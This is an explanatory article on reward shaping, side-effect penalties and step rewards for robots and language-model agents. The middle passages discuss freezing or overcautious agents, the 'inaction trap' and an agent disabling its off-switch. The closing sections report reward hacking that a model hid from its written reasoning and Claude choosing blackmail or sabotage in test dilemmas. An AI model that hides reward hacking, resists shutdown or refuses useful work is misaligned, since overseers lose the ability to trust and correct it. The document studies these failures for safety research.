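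Few designers have the exact solution. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a constant, as the potential. In tests on 40 Atari video games, scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and more than doubled in five, but fell in six. The median score rose from 45% to 60% of human level. The counts of improved games somewhat overstate the benefit, because they use the best of six values of the constant for each game.

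Adamczyk and colleagues proved that learning converges in the tabular case for multipliers between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 at the discount factor they used. The best multiplier across the Atari games was about 2, or about 400 times the upper limit. Negative multipliers, which the proof covers, did worse than no shaping. The proof was therefore a poor guide to which multipliers would work with neural networks.

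A language model can also supply the potential, by scoring how close the agent seems to be to completing its current subgoal. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) confirmed on a three-state example that even wildly wrong scores leave the best policy unchanged. They also note that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, because it can direct exploration away from useful states. They had to switch shaping off in their own training runs because scoring every step was too slow, so we can't learn from those runs whether such scores help in practice.

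### Different habits at the end of training

Training eventually stops, so these effects can persist in the finished policy. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at a commanded speed. One group of agents received only basic rewards, mainly for following the command. A second group also received direct rewards at every step for an upright body, a body height of 0.60 metres and well-aligned legs. A third received the same terms as potentials, which reward improvements in posture. Each group had ten runs.

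The potentials sped up learning only slightly, but they made the results more reliable. The variance between runs was 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct rewards and 2.025 for the basic rewards alone. Results also changed much less than with direct rewards when Jeon and colleagues varied the weights of the extra terms from a tenth to ten times the original values. With large direct rewards, agents concentrated on posture and ran less well.

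Agents with direct rewards ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the requested 0.60, while those with potentials ran at 0.639. The second result is better if the designer included the height only as a hint, because those agents earned slightly more on the basic rewards. But if the designer wanted that height for its own sake, the direct reward worked as intended.

Both kinds of shaping also corrected the gait of the basic agents, which ran with their legs turned inwards and often fell in fast turns. Strict potential-based shaping cannot change which policy is best, but it could have led agents out of a poor gait that they would otherwise have kept.

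However, the shaping in this experiment departed slightly from the strict form. Jeon and colleagues found that learning became unstable with the discount factor in the shaping term, so they left it out and used Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to every step. At their discount factor of 0.99, the agents in effect still received 1% of the direct reward. Leaving out the discount factor may be worthwhile for a running robot, but it can undo the guarantee. In the road-crossing game, a constant potential of 10 without the discount would give 0 for every ordinary move and subtract 10 on reaching the goal, which cancels the goal reward. Crossing an empty road would then earn the agent the same total reward as never crossing.

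### Learning to wait beside a real road

All these agents trained in simulation, where the only consequence of a death is a restart. A delivery robot that learned beside a real road would have real accidents while its policy improved. With either potential in the road-crossing table, enough training should in theory produce a robot that waits for lorries and crosses when the road is clear, but the theorem doesn't limit how often the robot steps in front of a lorry before then. In LavaCrossing with the smaller view, the potential that led to the fastest learning also more than doubled the share of early episodes that ended in death. A designer who cares about accidents during training therefore has to measure them separately from learning speed.

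## Is an agent that keeps still harmless?

In the road-crossing game, a designer can prevent all accidents by keeping the agent on the kerb. Stillness also looks safe more generally, because an agent that does nothing leaves the world much as it would be if the agent were switched off. Researchers who study side effects (changes to the surroundings that the task did not require and the reward does not count) therefore often measure harm against what would happen if the agent did nothing. This comparison works at the kerb, but less well when the agent is in the way of something.

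### A car in the agent's own lane

Suppose the agent is in row 4 and a car one square to its right is driving towards it. A second car is about to drive into the square above the agent. The table gives the returns in the game as designed, assuming the road is clear after the first move.

| Action | Result | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | the first car hits the agent | −9.9 |
| Up | the second car hits the agent | −10 |
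| Left, then up four times | the agent crosses | 9.5 |
| Down, then up five times | the agent crosses | 9.3 |

With penalties as small as the game's, the agent dodges. But a designer who wanted a calm agent might forbid sideways and backward moves instead of penalising them. The agent could then only stay or move up. Both end in a crash, and the agent would stay because staying earns an extra 0.1. When a crash is certain unless the agent dodges, penalties would have to reach about 19.5 to have the same effect.

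The game also leaves out the effect on other road users. If drivers braked for the agent instead of hitting it, standing in row 4 forever would earn 10 and crossing would earn 9.7. The best policy would be to block the lane permanently, and the reward has no term for the resulting queue of cars.

### Robots and cars that stop in the way

Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check before they proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests piled up and the delays added to congestion on already overloaded streets.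 Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the cars stopped because a reward favoured stopping, so the incident is evidence that keeping still can do harm, but not evidence about shaping.

The harm can also grow with the number of stopped vehicles. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, so clearing the jam might have required moving particular cars first. Smith has argued for a stricter definition of "minimal risk condition", the engineering term for the state an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. Under that definition, a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not has failed to reach a minimal risk condition. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that in an earthquake or a fire, hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency crews.

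In July 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, and told them their vehicles must get out of the way. Some of the cars had blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had driven into active emergency scenes, so stopping was not always the mistake. Texas had already tightened its rules after robotaxis blocked first responders (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026).

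Robots that move among pedestrians have a version of this fault called the freezing robot problem. *TASC* (2026) explains that a planner that does not model how people make room for a robot ends up classifying every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops. *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of guide robots for blind people, describes robots that stop even when a usable path exists, and calls the problem an ongoing challenge.

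Stopping can also confuse people. *Walking with Robots* (2026) uses video recordings from an airport to describe a cleaning robot that stopped in front of passengers, who could not tell whether it was giving way. They began to walk round it just as it started moving again, and a mother and child had to hurry to get past. Unlike a person at a kerb, who usually shows why they are waiting by looking at the traffic, a robot that merely stops leaves others to guess the reason.

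Newer methods do better in some crowds. *HiCrowd* (2026) reports no collisions or freezing in 20 trials in a busy science museum, often with about ten people to avoid. Even if the trials were independent, 20 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. A human supervisor also held the robot's handle throughout. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) adds that many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report tests at controlled densities beyond those used in development.

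### Penalising side effects by comparison with doing nothing

Listing every harm that an agent might do is impractical, so researchers have looked for a general penalty on side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward as

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state),

where d measures how far the current state deviates from a baseline and β sets the strength of the penalty. The baseline usually describes what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

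A simple choice for d is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. This measure reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

The sum runs over all N states s. R(x; s) is the reachability of s from x, which is 1 if the agent is already at s and is multiplied by a discount factor for each step the agent needs to reach it. Without this discount, R is the probability that the agent can ever reach s.

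If we ignore the agent's position, a room with two vases, each either intact or broken, has four possible states. The agent can reach all four while both vases are intact. After it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach two of them, so without discounting d = 2/4 = 0.5. After it breaks both, it can no longer reach three, and d = 3/4 = 0.75. An agent that has to break one vase to do its task therefore still has a reason to spare the other.

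Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards that have nothing to do with the task. For each auxiliary reward i, the agent learns a separate set of Q-values, Qᵢ(s, a). It then receives

task reward − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, stay)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, stay),

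where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the room with two vases, let one auxiliary reward give 1 for every step that ends with the left vase intact, and let another do the same for the right vase. With γ = 0.99, each is worth 100 if the agent stays put. Breaking the left vase reduces one value to 0 and leaves the other at 100, so the fraction is 100/200 = 0.5. At λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments, the agent loses 0.335 by breaking the vase, and will go round it if the detour costs less than that.

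This works even if the designer never thinks of vases. Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards at random, and in a small grid, five were enough to stop the agent from wedging a crate into a corner. They argue that this works because damage tends to reduce the value of many goals at once, including ones that nobody specified.

### When the penalty causes new trouble

Much depends on what the agent's effects are compared with. The three usual baselines each create an incentive of their own.

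| Baseline | The current state is compared with | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world as it was at the start | the agent prevents changes that would have happened anyway |
| Inaction | the world as it would be if the agent had never acted | the agent undoes its own work |
| Stepwise inaction | the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its last action | the agent has no reason to stop harm that is already on its way |

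Krakovna and colleagues tested for interference, the result in the first row, in a small sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a diner, who eats it. The agent's only task is to reach a goal square, which takes equally long whether or not it touches the dish. When the starting state was the baseline, eating the sushi counted as an irreversible change, and agents with either relative reachability or attainable utility penalties took the dish off the belt.

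In a second test, the agent earned 50 for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the inaction baseline treats an intact vase as a deviation and keeps penalising the agent for it. Many of the penalised agents collected the reward and then undid the task by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because it compares each action only with skipping that action.

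*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the weakness of the stepwise baseline with an example about a door. An agent has to leave a house, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. To catch such delayed effects, the method simulates doing nothing for some time after each action. The agent is therefore penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

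Similarly, a driverless car that enters a junction and then does nothing will block it, so the car is penalised for entering, even if it would have driven straight through. Once the car is inside, stopping counts as doing nothing and incurs no penalty. Comparing its actions with never having set out would give the car a reason to clear the junction, but would also bring back the incentive to undo completed work.

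Krakovna and colleagues also defined interference formally. An auxiliary reward for avoiding side effects gives the agent an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed, some policy earns more than the baseline policy. Their remedy rewards the agent for keeping future tasks achievable, but only tasks that would also have been achievable by default. In the sushi restaurant, a version that learned approximate values interfered 0.64 times per episode without this restriction and 0.05 times with it. They stress that the baseline represents what happens by default, which need not be safe. If doing nothing has bad results, the method does not attribute them to the agent.

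For the agent in row 4, the default is a crash. Relative reachability adds no penalty for dodging, because dodging only keeps more states within reach. Attainable utility preservation penalises increases as well as decreases in the auxiliary reward the agent could collect. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which the episode continues. Under that reward, staying is worth 0 and dodging is worth up to 100, so the formula above divides by zero. A later version has no divisor, and at λ = 0.2 it would subtract 20 for dodging. Since the agent can earn at most about 10 afterwards, dodging is worth no more than −10.2, so the agent would do better to let the car hit it, which is worth −9.9.

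Turner and colleagues penalised gains as well as losses in what an agent can achieve, because an agent that expects its designers to switch it off would gain greatly by avoiding shutdown. In their test, an agent with a perfect model of its world left the off-switch alone under this penalty, while relative reachability and a version that penalised only losses did not prevent the agent from disabling it. But the penalty does not distinguish a shutdown that the designers want from a crash, which also ends the episode.

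Penalties can also stop an agent from acting. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the fraction in the penalty is 1. With a goal reward of 1, the agent receives 1 − λ for finishing its task, and it never finished when λ was above 1. *RLVP* (2026) calls this outcome the inaction trap and found that training on a penalty without an outcome reward reduced task success to zero in every run.

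### The SafeLife experiments

These tests used tiny grids with one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a richer test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked squares or removing red ones, and then leaves through an exit. The task reward does not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

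Wainwright and Eckersley measured side effects by comparing the board after the agent's run with the board as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Because some levels are random, they sampled 1,000 successive boards for each case and calculated how far cells would have to move to turn one average pattern into the other. During training they used a cruder penalty, subtracting λ for every cell that differed from its starting value and adding it back if the cell changed back. They tested each agent ten times on each of 100 levels, with a limit of 1,000 steps.

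On levels without spawners, a moderate penalty (λ = 1) helped somewhat. In the removal task, it reduced damage to green patterns from 0.27 to 0.19 of the possible maximum, while the share of the task completed fell from 76% to 70%. In the creation task, damage fell from 0.35 to 0.21 and completion from 48% to 42%, but the average run lengthened from 499 to 773 steps. Results on the removal task were much worse on levels with spawners.

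| Penalty λ | Task completed | Steps | Damage to green patterns | Disturbance of yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 29% | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 1% | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Random variation alone produces a yellow score of about 0.1. At λ = 0.5 the agents destroyed the spawners, since every new yellow cell was a change from the starting state. This is interference, as in the sushi restaurant, but at a larger scale. At λ = 1.5 they caused almost no damage because they did almost nothing. In a separate navigation task, where the agent only had to find the exit, even λ = 0.1 cut the completion rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing damage.

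Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes later sweeps on the same benchmark. In the removal task with spawners, small penalties made little difference. Above λ of about 0.35, performance collapsed, and side effects fell towards zero only after it had done so, with no good setting in between. The sweeps combined the results into one score:

75 × reward + 25 × (1 − steps/1000) − 200 × side effects.

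In SafeLife, an agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores exactly 0. Every trained agent in the sweep scored below 0 on the creation task, so standing still was the best policy anyone had found by this measure. But SafeLife has no road users for a motionless agent to hold up, so its score could not have included that harm.

The discount factor γ mattered because the creation task gives the agent 3 points for a new cell in a marked square and takes them back if the cell dies. Early in training, the agent's patterns usually collapse. If a cell dies k steps after the agent creates it, the net gain is 3 × (1 − γᵏ). For k = 20, that is 1.37 at γ = 0.97 but only 0.55 at γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, this gain approaches zero, so the agent has almost no reason to create anything.

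A low discount factor has the opposite drawback. In SafeLife, cells next to the agent neither die nor come to life, so an agent can preserve an unstable pattern by standing beside it. Suppose leaving loses 3 points at once but lets the agent earn 6 later. At γ = 0.9, leaving is worthwhile only if the 6 points are at most 6 steps away. At γ = 0.97 the limit is 22 steps, and at 0.99 it is 68. Wainwright and Eckersley saw agents get stuck guarding patterns this way, and settled on 0.97 as a compromise after initial trials. Varying γ made little difference compared with λ in the sweeps described by Weights & Biases, which used the navigation task, where there are no patterns to create.

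### Better penalties since then

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife. Their single auxiliary reward came from a small neural network trained on images from random exploration. They raised λ gradually, from 0.001 to 0.1, so that the agent could learn the task before the penalty became strong. On creation levels with spawners, the agents earned 111% as much reward as unpenalised agents and caused 39% as many side effects. Agents penalised for changes from the starting state usually earned no reward on these levels.

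The improvement varied between tasks. In an easy removal task, the method prevented only a quarter of the side effects. Turner and colleagues also tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, so the results are weaker evidence of how the agents would behave in new surroundings. Raising the final λ to 0.5 made the agents more cautious, and at still higher values they stopped moving entirely. Even with a better measure of side effects, the strength of the penalty still had to be set correctly.

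Newer methods involve the same choices. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to control particular features of their surroundings and penalises changes to all the others, measured from the starting state. This penalty is simple to calculate, but in a world that changes by itself it encourages the agent to interfere, as in the sushi restaurant. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the strength of the penalty during operation, raising it after harmful outcomes and lowering it after safe ones. Its guarantee depends on having a safe fallback action. Staying put can be that action at the kerb, but not in row 4 with a car one square away.

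## What happens when language-model agents are penalised or paid for single steps?

Agents built on language models act by writing. A step may be a command for a computer to run, a request to an airline's booking system, or the agent's next line in a phone call. A line of the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts also counts as a step. A patient agent that phones companies on a customer's behalf waits on hold, does not keep ringing someone who does not answer, and checks a booking before changing it. Designers can reward or penalise any of these steps, but as with robots and games, the easiest way to avoid a penalty is often to do nothing.

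### Learning from several attempts at one task

In a common training method, the model attempts the same task several times and a program scores each attempt, for example with 1 if the final result passes a test and 0 if it fails. Each attempt then has an advantage,

advantage = reward of the attempt − average reward of the group,

which developers often divide by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average is 0.25, so the success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has −0.25.

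*RLVP*, a July 2026 paper by Bojie Li of Pine AI and Noah Shi of the University of Washington, points out two gaps in this method. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The outcome reward also doesn't depend on how the agent reached its result. An agent that rings a customer once earns the same as one that rings ten times if both resolve the billing dispute. Training favours ringing ten times if that resolves more disputes.

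A penalty on single steps can fill both gaps. Suppose all four attempts fail, and in one of them the agent rings again after a refusal, for a penalty of 0.2. The group's average is now −0.05, so that attempt has an advantage of −0.15 and the other three have +0.05. The agent learns not to ring again even though it cannot yet do the task. More generally, if P is the total of an attempt's step rewards and β is their weight, the spread of rewards within a group is

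Var(outcome + βP) = Var(outcome) + β²Var(P) + 2β Cov(outcome, P).

When all the attempts in a group have the same outcome, only the middle term is left, so step rewards help only if the attempts differ in P. A penalty easily meets this condition early in training, when some attempts usually include a bad move and others don't.

But in one of the three attempts with an advantage of +0.05, the agent might never have picked up the phone. That attempt would get the same advantage as one in which the agent followed the rule and worked on the dispute.

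### A penalty on destructive commands

In *RLVP*, a program checks every action against a list of rules. A forbidden action, such as a destructive command, receives −λ, and an action that fulfils a duty, such as reading a file before overwriting it, receives +β. The penalty applies only to the text of the offending action, so training discourages that step rather than the whole attempt. The method normalises the outcome rewards and the step rewards separately before combining them. If normalising includes dividing each set by its spread, doubling both λ and β changes nothing, and a designer can't work out break-even points from the reward table alone, as they can in the road-crossing game. The balance between outcome and step rewards then depends on the weight of each in the combined total.

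The first tests used simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. The rules resembled everyday patience: agents had to check a precondition before acting, avoid repeating a request that someone had just refused, and read before changing anything. Agents rewarded only for the outcome learned the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every episode. With the step rewards, almost all episodes had no violations, success stayed high, and the agents took about as many actions as before. The result held for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

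A harder test used TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which each step is a real command in an isolated computer system. Here the penalty applied to destructive actions such as deleting directories or dropping a database. The table gives averages over five training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Measure | Outcome reward alone | Outcome reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |
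| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

Violations per productive action fell from about 0.9 to about 0.05 under the penalty, so the agents did not avoid violations by doing less. The effect on success is much less certain, because both success rates are low and the runs varied widely. A rough 95% interval for the change runs from −12 to +7 percentage points, so the penalty could have removed nearly all of the agent's success or raised it by more than half. *RLVP* acknowledges that a more capable model would be a better test.

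None of these agents made a phone call. *RLVP* presents its tasks as proxies for live use, and the mechanism is expected to carry over, but not the numbers. Li's employer, Pine AI, sells an assistant that phones companies for its users, so it has a commercial interest in the method as well as a practical need for it. A coding agent planned the work, ran the experiments and wrote the paper, while Li and Shi specified and reviewed the work by voice. Some details in the paper are inconsistent. For example, the chart of results on the simulated tasks gives the number of runs as three in its title and five in its caption.

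### The inaction trap

The clearest evidence in *RLVP* for the inaction trap, in which penalties alone teach an agent to do nothing, is an experiment in its appendix. A 30-billion-parameter model was trained to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. The experiment compared five kinds of step reward, running each three times.

| Step reward | Result |
|---|---|
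| Credit for any valid proof step | kept proving theorems in all three runs |
| Credit for reducing the number of goals left to prove | kept proving theorems in all three runs |
| The same credit, but only if the proof succeeds in the end | kept proving theorems in all three runs, with the most consistent results |
| Penalty for errors, plus credit for progress | collapsed in two runs and reached 100% in one |
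| Penalty for errors alone | collapsed to about zero in all three runs |

The agents with only a penalty avoided errors by not attempting proofs. Adding a credit made recovery possible but far from reliable. This mixed result may come from the choice of an error penalty, which suits theorem proving badly because finding a proof normally involves trying steps that fail. Passing the test in the first row shows only that an agent kept acting. It isn't evidence that the reward is hard to exploit, because an agent can collect credit for valid but useless steps.

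An outcome reward is supposed to keep the agent out of the trap, but whether it succeeds depends on its size relative to the penalties. On TerminalBench, the agents trained on the outcome alone succeeded 12.2% of the time and committed 3.71 violations per episode. If a designer simply added a penalty of λ per violation to an outcome reward of 1, their behaviour would be worth

0.122 − 3.71λ,

which is negative when λ is above about 0.033. An agent that couldn't separate the productive commands from the harmful ones would then do better to stop. After training with penalties, the corresponding limit is 0.097/0.66, or about 0.15. The same penalty can thus be too large for a beginner and acceptable for an agent that has learned to avoid most violations. Separate normalisation changes this calculation, but a weak outcome reward still leaves the penalty to do most of the teaching.

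In a test based on airline customer service, some reasonable rules discouraged an agent from doing useful work. The agent had to decide whether the airline's policy allowed each customer's request. Under generic rules, such as confirming before calling the booking system, it stopped making risky calls altogether within a few rounds of training. The paper advises keeping the outcome reward in place, but if the designers did so here, it was not enough to prevent this. Rules taken from the airline's procedures, such as looking up a reservation before modifying it, avoided the collapse when the designers phased them out early, but they never beat the outcome reward on average. With the outcome reward alone, the average training score rose from 0.09 to 0.50 in 20 rounds, while with rules about which changes the policy allowed, it rose from 0.10 to 0.35. Such rules can exclude forbidden changes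 but can't identify which permitted change the customer wants.

### Four rules for designing a penalty

*RLVP* draws four design rules from these experiments. The first is to penalise specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid every unproductive step by taking no steps. Penalising a lack of progress would also discourage waiting when the task requires it. Suppose a phone agent has a 60% chance of earning a reward of 1 if it waits 30 minutes on hold, and the designer subtracts 0.05 for each minute without progress. The expected return from waiting is 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9, so the agent should hang up at once. A penalty for a specific action, such as ringing again within an hour, would not discourage this waiting.

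The rule doesn't cover harmful omissions, such as failing to warn a customer before a deadline, because there is no action for a program to penalise. *RLVP* would instead reward the warning. This can make less difference than it seems, because training compares each attempt with its group's average. If one warning is due in every attempt and the reward applies to the whole attempt, adding 0.1 for giving the warning produces the same advantages as subtracting 0.1 for omitting it. The choice matters when the agent can influence how many duties it has, since penalising each omission encourages it to take on fewer duties, while rewarding each fulfilled duty encourages it to take on more, perhaps including needless ones. Rudin and colleagues broke the first rule by penalising robots for stalling, but away from the target their robot could avoid the penalty only by moving.

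The second rule is to keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act and never to use a penalty as the only signal. The third is to pair each penalty with a credit for the corresponding good action. An agent penalised for overwriting unread files might stop editing files, whereas a credit for reading them first encourages it to keep editing. In the simulated tasks, agents without these credits learned good behaviour more slowly and less reliably.

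The fourth rule is that the agent must be able to discover the good behaviour and the check must be hard to fool. The first part matters because a bonus for checking before acting, however large, can't teach an agent that never checks. In one experiment, the agent had to read an access-control file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the write appeared to succeed but did nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even with this requirement in its instructions, so it never earned the credit for doing so. Every method that relied on rewards alone ended with no successes. After the designers added a single demonstration, the agent succeeded every time on new cases.

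When a designer can't write a simple rule for a task, a language model can judge whether the agent behaved patiently, and its answer can be used as a reward. *RLVP* tried this with the agent's own model as the judge. In a customer-service task where the agent was failing every attempt, the judge flagged every violation that the rule program found, and 94% of the violations it flagged were real. Yet agents trained on its judgements committed about 0.94 violations per episode and never succeeded at the task. When the rule program supplied the reward instead, violations fell to 0.38 per episode and success averaged 33%.

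The paper calls the rule program decisive in every run, but its reported average success of 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.47, suggests otherwise. One run at 100% and two at zero would give those figures. When used to analyse finished attempts at the airline task, the model's judgements predicted failures that broke no explicit rule much better than the rules about permitted changes did. But when used as a training reward on the same task, they drove the agent's score to zero.

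Some step rewards can also produce busywork. In a software-repair experiment, an agent earned reward for running tests and editing code, and lost it for repeating failed commands or leaving edits untested. By the end of training, two runs averaged 7.6 and 12.9 test runs per episode but fixed essentially no bugs. The model was too weak for the task, and agents trained on the outcome alone fixed none either. The penalised habits became rarer, but much of the rise in testing came directly from the reward for running tests. In other cases, agents that kept receiving step rewards after they had learned a task drifted towards overlong episodes full of needless compliance. A phone agent, for example, could confirm the same account number five times. *RLVP* therefore recommends phasing the rewards out.

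### Paying for each step of reasoning

Step rewards can also reward progress, as in the theorem-proving experiments, where agents earned credit whenever the number of goals left to prove fell. The 4-billion-parameter agents with this credit reached 90% success after 4.4 rounds of training on average, compared with 7.0 for those with only an outcome reward. Both groups ended at about 100%. With 30 billion parameters, the credit also made training more reliable. All five runs with it finished, while three of the five without it broke down under the same optimiser. Repeating the runs was important because an earlier single run had shown a 2.4-fold speed-up, but a second run of the identical set-up showed a slowdown.

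*RLVP* calls this credit a potential, but it has the guarantee of potential-based shaping only if the agent is also penalised when the number of goals rises. Otherwise, an agent that splits one goal into two and proves both earns two credits instead of the one it would earn by proving the original goal directly.

Rewarding progress also doesn't help if the agent never makes any. In software repair, a natural measure of progress is the fraction of failing tests that now pass. Of 48 repair tasks, two-thirds had only one failing test, so this measure could not show partial progress. On the rest, a model with 30 billion parameters made 156 attempts, none of which got a failing test to pass.

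Most reasoning can't be verified by a proof checker, so developers have trained separate models, called process reward models, to judge each step. *RLVP* describes their record as mixed and notes that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, abandoned them as inevitably open to reward hacking. It also cites *Stop Summation*, a 2025 paper by Jie Cheng and colleagues, which found that training often collapses when a model's reward is the sum of its step scores.

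Summing step scores has the same weakness as the stay bonus. If each sound line of reasoning scores 0.9, ten lines earn 9 and twenty earn 18, even if the last ten restate the first ten. *Stop Summation* proposes using the lowest step score instead, so both versions earn 0.9 and padding doesn't raise the reward. But each extra line is then another chance of a low score, which can make a model slightly too brief on a problem that needs a long argument.

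A penalty on length attacks padding more directly, by charging the model for each step or word. It can also teach the model to give up. Suppose an honest attempt at a problem takes 40 steps, giving up takes 5, and a correct answer earns 1. With a charge of c per step and a probability p of success, the honest attempt is better only if

p − 40c > −5c, or c < p/35.

The penalty can be as high as about 0.029 when success is certain, but only about 0.0029 when the chance of success is one in ten. A penalty that removes padding on easy problems can therefore make the model quit on hard ones, where patience matters most. The group comparison makes this worse, because when every attempt in a group fails, the shortest one gets the highest reward. Penalising only successful attempts would remove that incentive, since all failures would then get the same reward.

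*RLVP* tested a penalty for each step on a task with four stages of file operations. The penalty made training less efficient, and the paper describes it as useful only on very long tasks. This is some evidence against routine length penalties, but it comes from one small agent task, and the test did not measure whether agents stopped too early.

### Penalising what a model writes about its plans

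Penalising an action makes an agent less likely to take it, while penalising a line of reasoning makes the agent less likely to write that line. When Google released Gemini 4 Argon, it described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the company's safety work on the model. The measurements come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

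During this small run, which was not part of any production model, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The model left 11.2% of its hacks unmentioned at the start and 36.4% at the end. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while mentioned hacks fell by only about 10%. Anyone who judged the model by how often it wrote about hacking would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

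Google compared this with a similar run in which the reward could no longer depend on the written reasoning. In that run, the model wrote about hacking roughly as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the first run. With only two runs, the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is as expected, because the penalty made openly discussed shortcuts less rewarding than silent ones without making the shortcuts themselves less useful.

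Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scored higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not yet exist. Greater control could make it easier for a model to omit what the penalty targets.

The same could happen with patience. If a designer penalises a booking agent for writing that it will skip a check, the agent can avoid the penalty by skipping the check silently. It is safer to penalise the agent for changing the booking without first looking it up, because that penalty depends on what the agent did. It also leaves the agent's reasoning as evidence of why the agent acted too soon.

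### Does the behaviour carry over to new situations?

A phone agent that has learned from a step penalty not to ring the same person repeatedly might still send that person ten emails, because the penalty applied only to calls. Whether it also becomes more considerate by email depends on what it learned from the calls. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a similar question about ethical behaviour in Claude, Anthropic's language model. They tested the model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

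They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas. This training used imitation, not step rewards, although they report that reinforcement learning on the same kinds of prompts had similar effects. The table gives average misbehaviour across the three tests.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
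| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasons, in similar dilemmas | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Examples that showed just the right choice helped only a little, even though they all resembled the test. Examples that also gave reasons for the choice worked much better. The advice examples worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas resembling the test, though they contained less than a twentieth as much text and the model itself faced no dilemma and took no actions in them. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the company's statement of its intended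 character.

Training on the similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not on separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did better on the audits too. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on situations similar to a test can hide a problem without removing much of it. Likewise, an agent penalised in training for repeated phone calls could score perfectly on tests involving phone calls and remain impatient elsewhere.

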